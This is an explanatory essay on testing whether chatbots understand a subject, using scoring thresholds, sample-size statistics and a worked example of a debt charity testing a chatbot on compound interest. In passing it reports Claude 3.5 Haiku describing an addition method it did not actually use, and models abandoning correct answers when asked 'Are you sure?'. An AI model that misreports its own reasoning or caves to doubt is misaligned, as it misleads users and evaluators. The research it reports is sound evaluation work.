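In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) also judge a system only by its answers, but they don't require it to imitate anyone. The examiner first chooses a scope, the set of questions that make up the subject. "Arithmetic" is too vague, since a ten-year-old and a professor have to answer different questions to show they understand it. The scope should also include natural rewordings of each question.

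Formally, the examiner specifies:

- *Q*, the set of questions, with a probability of drawing each one, so that common or important questions can count for more;
- *A*, the set of possible answers, which includes "I don't know";
- *S*(*q*, *a*), a score from 0 to 1 for giving answer *a* to question *q*. An answer that scores 0 is *ridiculous*.

If ans(*q*) is the system's answer to *q*, the system understands the scope when both of these hold for a question drawn at random:

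average of *S*(*q*, ans(*q*)) ≥ *PG*

probability that *S*(*q*, ans(*q*)) = 0 ≤ *RID*

*PG* is the passing grade, for example 0.7. *RID* is the highest acceptable rate of ridiculous answers and should be tiny, for example 0.001. A chatbot that answers 95 per cent of questions perfectly and the rest absurdly fails despite its average of 0.95, while a student who averages 0.75 can pass if the weaker answers are incomplete rather than absurd. People judge one another in a similar way. A driving instructor would worry more about a pupil who occasionally took red to mean "go" than about one who parked badly.

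The score for "I don't know" depends on the question. It is a ridiculous answer to "What is 1 + 1?" but may be the best answer to a question that nobody can settle. The definition also allows rare lapses, because people who understand a subject have them too and no finite test could show that a system never has any.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham defend this ability-based account with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's principle that two ideas with exactly the same practical consequences are the same idea. They therefore see no point in looking inside a system for a deeper understanding that makes no difference to its answers. Block's machine, with its stored conversations, would meet their definition of understanding, and anyone who thinks that absurd will reject the definition.

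Examiners also have to decide which answers are ridiculous, and two who decide differently could reach opposite verdicts. But they would know exactly where they disagreed, unlike people in most arguments about understanding.

In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that the language models of the time understood some very narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries, but no substantial ones. Later models have to be tested separately.

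### How many questions are enough

Nobody can ask every question about a subject, but an examiner can draw questions at random and calculate how far the results might mislead. Suppose a chatbot gives ridiculous answers at a rate *r*. The chance that it gives none in *n* random questions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 per cent and 300 questions, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A chatbot that gives ridiculous answers to at least 1 per cent of questions has a less than 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 without one. If a chatbot does get through them, the examiner can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of ridiculous answers is below about 1 per cent. For *n* questions with no ridiculous answers, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

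The average score is also uncertain. This table uses Leyton-Brown and Shoham's method for both:

| Random questions | Upper limit on the rate of ridiculous answers, if there were none | Likely range of the true average, if the chatbot scored 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 81–96% |
| 300 | 1% | 85–94% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 88–92% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 89–91% |

A few hundred questions give a fair idea of the average quality of a chatbot's answers, but ruling out rare ridiculous ones takes far more. Suppose an examiner wants a 95 per cent chance that the chatbot will give no ridiculous answers in its next 100. Its rate of ridiculous answers must then be at most about one in 2,000, and showing this takes about 5,800 questions without a ridiculous answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 questions as a rule of thumb. If a person has to mark each answer for ten dollars, a test of that size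 costs $100,000, and the examiner has to pay again for the next version of the model.

These limits hold only for questions drawn at random from the scope, not for well-known puzzles or questions a critic picked because chatbots get them wrong.

Random questions can also miss a narrow weakness. If one question in 200 involves a negative interest rate, and a chatbot gives absurd answers to all of those and no others, it has a 22 per cent chance of giving none in 300 random questions. An examiner who suspects such a weakness should test for it separately.

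### What an explanation is worth

Teachers need far fewer questions than this, partly because they ask pupils to show their working. Leyton-Brown and Shoham write that "an explanation is worth a thousand questions". A teacher who sees only a pupil's correct answer to 23 times 47 learns little about how she would do on other multiplications. If the pupil also writes out her method, the teacher can predict her answers to thousands of them.

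They work this out by dividing the scope into the questions that the explained method covers and the rest. If the method is correct, the answers to the covered questions are not in doubt, so the examiner can test only the others. Say a sound method covers half the scope, and the chatbot gives no ridiculous answers to 150 random questions from the other half. Its rate of ridiculous answers is then below about 2 per cent in that half, and below about 1 per cent overall. Without the explanation, the examiner would have needed 300 questions to learn as much. If the method covered nine tenths of the scope, 30 questions would be enough.

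The calculation assumes that the system used the method it describes and would reliably do so wherever the method applies. Both assumptions are doubtful for chatbots. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when it had added in a different way, and models with potemkin understanding define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham therefore accept only explanations that set out an unambiguous procedure, such as an equation, a table or a program. They reject explanations like one ChatGPT gave them in November 2023. They told it that B happened during A, and that C started after A and ended before B did, then asked whether B or C started first. Either could have started first, but ChatGPT answered B and gave a tidy list of reasons.

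If the computer runs a program to produce the answer, the program is certainly the method used, so the first assumption is unnecessary. The second assumption still needs testing, because the chatbot has to recognise which questions the program fits.

### Who repairs a misunderstanding

People notice misunderstandings in conversation all the time, though they rarely test one another. If a friend says "Turn left here" and the driver asks "This one, or at the lights?", the driver has started what linguists call a repair. Either person can point out the problem or fix it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

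A tester can write something ambiguous and see whether the chatbot or the user clears up any misunderstanding. Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, did this with GPT-3.5 and argue that the user does the repair. They typed that they had dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke. GPT-3.5 assumed that the violin had broken and didn't ask. When they replied that "the other thing" broke, leaving small pieces of glass, it apologised and said that a bottle had been dropped. Its new answer took account of the glass, but not of the fact that the violin was what fell.

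They also asked GPT-3.5 whether 9791 is a prime number, which it is. GPT-3.5 said no, giving as its reason that 97 × 101 = 9797. They then asked twice whether it was sure, without giving it any new information. It changed its answer to yes the first time and back to no the second.

The dialogues above are a few chosen examples from a model that is long out of date. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, ran a much larger test of five models on about 5,100 mathematical word problems. Roughly half the problems had no answer, such as one in which Faye arranges her crayons in rows of −6. The models solved between 85 and 98 per cent of the answerable problems, but no model declined to give a number for more than 45 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

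The instructions may have caused some of these failures, because the researchers told the models to put the final answer in a box, which implies that an answer exists. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a number for an unanswerable problem, it still mentioned the difficulty about 70 per cent of the time.

The researchers then questioned the models' answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?" On the answerable problems, GPT-4o kept over 99 per cent of its correct answers, but also more than 70 per cent of its wrong ones. A 70-billion-weight model from DeepSeek corrected more than 60 per cent of its wrong answers to the same problems, but when asked "Are you sure?" it kept only 57 per cent of its correct ones. A system that could tell why an answer was right would keep its correct answers and give up its wrong ones. A test that challenged only wrong answers would therefore overstate the DeepSeek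 model's understanding, and one that challenged only correct answers would overstate GPT-4o's.

A chatbot could also score well by asking the user to clarify everything. *Pardon?* (2026) tests repair in models that process speech, and it prevents this by counting a request for clarification as a failure when the recording contains all the model needs. People, too, let harmless ambiguities pass, so a fair test uses requests with two reasonable readings that call for different answers, and accepts a reply that covers both.

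### Does this chatbot understand compound interest?

Chen and colleagues offer a procedure for deciding whether a system understands something:

1. Specify the system.
2. Specify the target.
3. Choose an account of understanding, and say whether the system's history or experience matters as well.
4. Check that the evidence suits that account and is broad enough for the claim. If it isn't, narrow the claim.
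5. State whether the system understands the target.

Imagine a charity that advises people in debt. It wants to know whether a certain chatbot understands compound interest before letting clients use it.

The charity should test the system that the clients will use. In this case, that is one version of the chatbot, at its normal settings and with a tool for running Python. The result will apply to the model and the tool together, so if the charity planned to switch the tool off, it would need to test the chatbot without it.

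The target is how savings and debts grow when interest is added to them, including the effect of fees, repayments and changes in the rate. It does not include tax or advice on investments. The basic rule is that an amount *P* growing at a rate *r* a year becomes, after *t* years,

*P*(1 + *r*)ᵗ

At 5 per cent, £1,000 becomes £1,050 after one year and £1,102.50 after two. The extra £2.50 in the second year is interest on the first year's interest.

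An ability-based account of understanding suits the charity, which needs good answers, however the chatbot arrives at them. The charity has no reason to require that the chatbot has ever owed money or worried about a bill.

The charity then writes five kinds of question, which cover much of Hills's list of abilities:

| Kind | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Define | How does compound interest differ from simple interest? | With compound interest, earlier interest earns interest too. |
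| Apply | How much does £1,370 become after seven years at 4.3 per cent a year? | £1,839.55 |
| Alter | £1,000 earns 5 per cent a year, but the bank moves all the interest to an account that pays nothing. How much is there in total after ten years? | £1,500, because the interest earns no interest. |
| Explain | Why does £1,000 at 5 per cent earn more than twice as much interest in 20 years as in ten? | The second ten years start from about £1,629 instead of £1,000. |
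| Spot an error | A client thinks that a debt growing by 1 per cent a month grows by 12 per cent in a year. Is that right? | No, it grows by about 12.7 per cent, because each month's interest is added to the debt. |

The definition is the weakest evidence, since thousands of web pages contain one. The altered question is much better evidence because the familiar formula gives the wrong answer, £1,628.89. If the chatbot gives that answer, the charity should check that it has taken in the unusual rule before drawing conclusions, for example by asking which account the interest goes to. The error questions should include some correct reasoning by clients, so that a chatbot that finds fault with everything doesn't score well.

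The test should also include conversations in which something needs to be clarified or corrected. A client who writes "I owe £2,000 at 2 per cent, so what will I owe in a year?" will owe £2,040 if the rate is yearly and about £2,536 if it is monthly. The chatbot should ask which it is or give both figures. After some correct answers and some wrong ones, the tester should ask the chatbot whether it is sure.

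The charity has to set the pass mark before it sees any answers. It might require a true average of at least 85 per cent and a rate of ridiculous answers below 1 per cent, and count it as ridiculous to say that an unpaid debt with interest will shrink. It then asks 300 random questions, 60 of each kind. An observed average of 90 per cent is just enough to meet the first requirement. For ridiculous answers, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's method gives three possible results:

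- none in 300 is a pass;
- nine or more is a fail;
- anything from one to eight leaves the matter open, and the charity has to ask more questions.

If clients ask 10,000 questions a year, a rate just under 1 per cent could mean almost 100 ridiculous answers to people in debt. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the charity would need the chatbot to answer about 3,000 test questions without a ridiculous answer. That is feasible for calculations, because a program can write and mark them, but people will have to mark the explanations.

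The charity should also score each kind of question separately, because a chatbot that got half the altered questions wrong and everything else right would still average 90 per cent. With only 60 questions of each kind, the separate scores are rough. A chatbot that scores 90 per cent on one kind could score only 78 per cent on a much larger set of the same kind.

Giving the same questions to some of the charity's own advisers would help. If they do badly too, the questions may be unclear or the pass mark too high. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of comparing machines with an idealised person who never makes mistakes.

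### What a look inside would add

If researchers had access to the model's weights, they could check whether it represents features such as the rate and whether interest earns interest. They could then change one of these representations while the model worked on a question, for example by replacing compound interest with simple interest. The answer for £1,000 at 5 per cent over ten years should then fall from £1,628.89 to £1,500, and the answers to other questions should change to match. Because this chatbot can use Python, they should also check whether the calculation it writes changes.

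Such a result would give the charity more reason to expect correct answers to untested questions, because the same mechanism would produce all the answers. On an ability-based account of understanding, the result would be valuable only for that reason.

Evidence that a chatbot encodes a law internally could not make up for bad answers. Chen and colleagues compare this to a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. We would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

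### Wording the conclusion

If the chatbot averaged 93 per cent, did well on every kind of question and gave no ridiculous answers, the charity could write:

> This version of the chatbot, with Python, understands compound interest on ordinary savings and debts well enough to meet our standard. We are 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its answers to such questions are ridiculous.

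The test could not show that the chatbot understands finance, that chatbots in general understand compound interest, or that the chatbot's next version will. It also could not show that the chatbot understands compound interest without Python, because it did not cover that case.

If the chatbot did well on everything except altered questions, Chen and colleagues' fourth step would allow the narrower claim that it understands the usual arrangements but not unusual ones. The charity should test that claim with new questions. Otherwise, it could credit any chatbot with understanding by excluding from the claim whatever the chatbot got wrong.

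### What would count against understanding

A single wrong figure would not count for much, because people who understand compound interest also press the wrong key. Failing Turing's game would not count at all. These results would count against the claim that the chatbot understands compound interest:

- It keeps giving £1,628.89 and similar figures when the interest goes to a separate account, although it can say correctly where the interest goes.
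- It defines compound interest correctly but can't tell which of two accounts pays it.
- It gives the right answer to a question and the wrong one when the tester rewords it or changes the names.
- It gives up correct answers when a client doubts them, and has no better reason than the doubt.
- It gives nine or more ridiculous answers in 300.

The tester can check for each of these patterns again with new numbers. If the pattern disappears, the first result probably came from a slip or a badly worded question. If it persists, the charity should conclude that the chatbot lacks at least that part of the ability, however well it writes.

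Some critics would not accept any score as evidence of understanding. The cognitive scientist Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, calls their view "axiomatic rejection". If language models by definition can't understand, then any test they pass must be a bad one, even if people now accept it as evidence that other people understand. Trott prefers to judge by behaviour, but grants that critics may care about something behaviour can't reveal, such as grounding. He argues that those critics should say exactly what would satisfy them. A critic of the charity's test might answer that the chatbot would need to have handled money. The charity could then ask which of its clients' questions that experience would help the chatbot answer.
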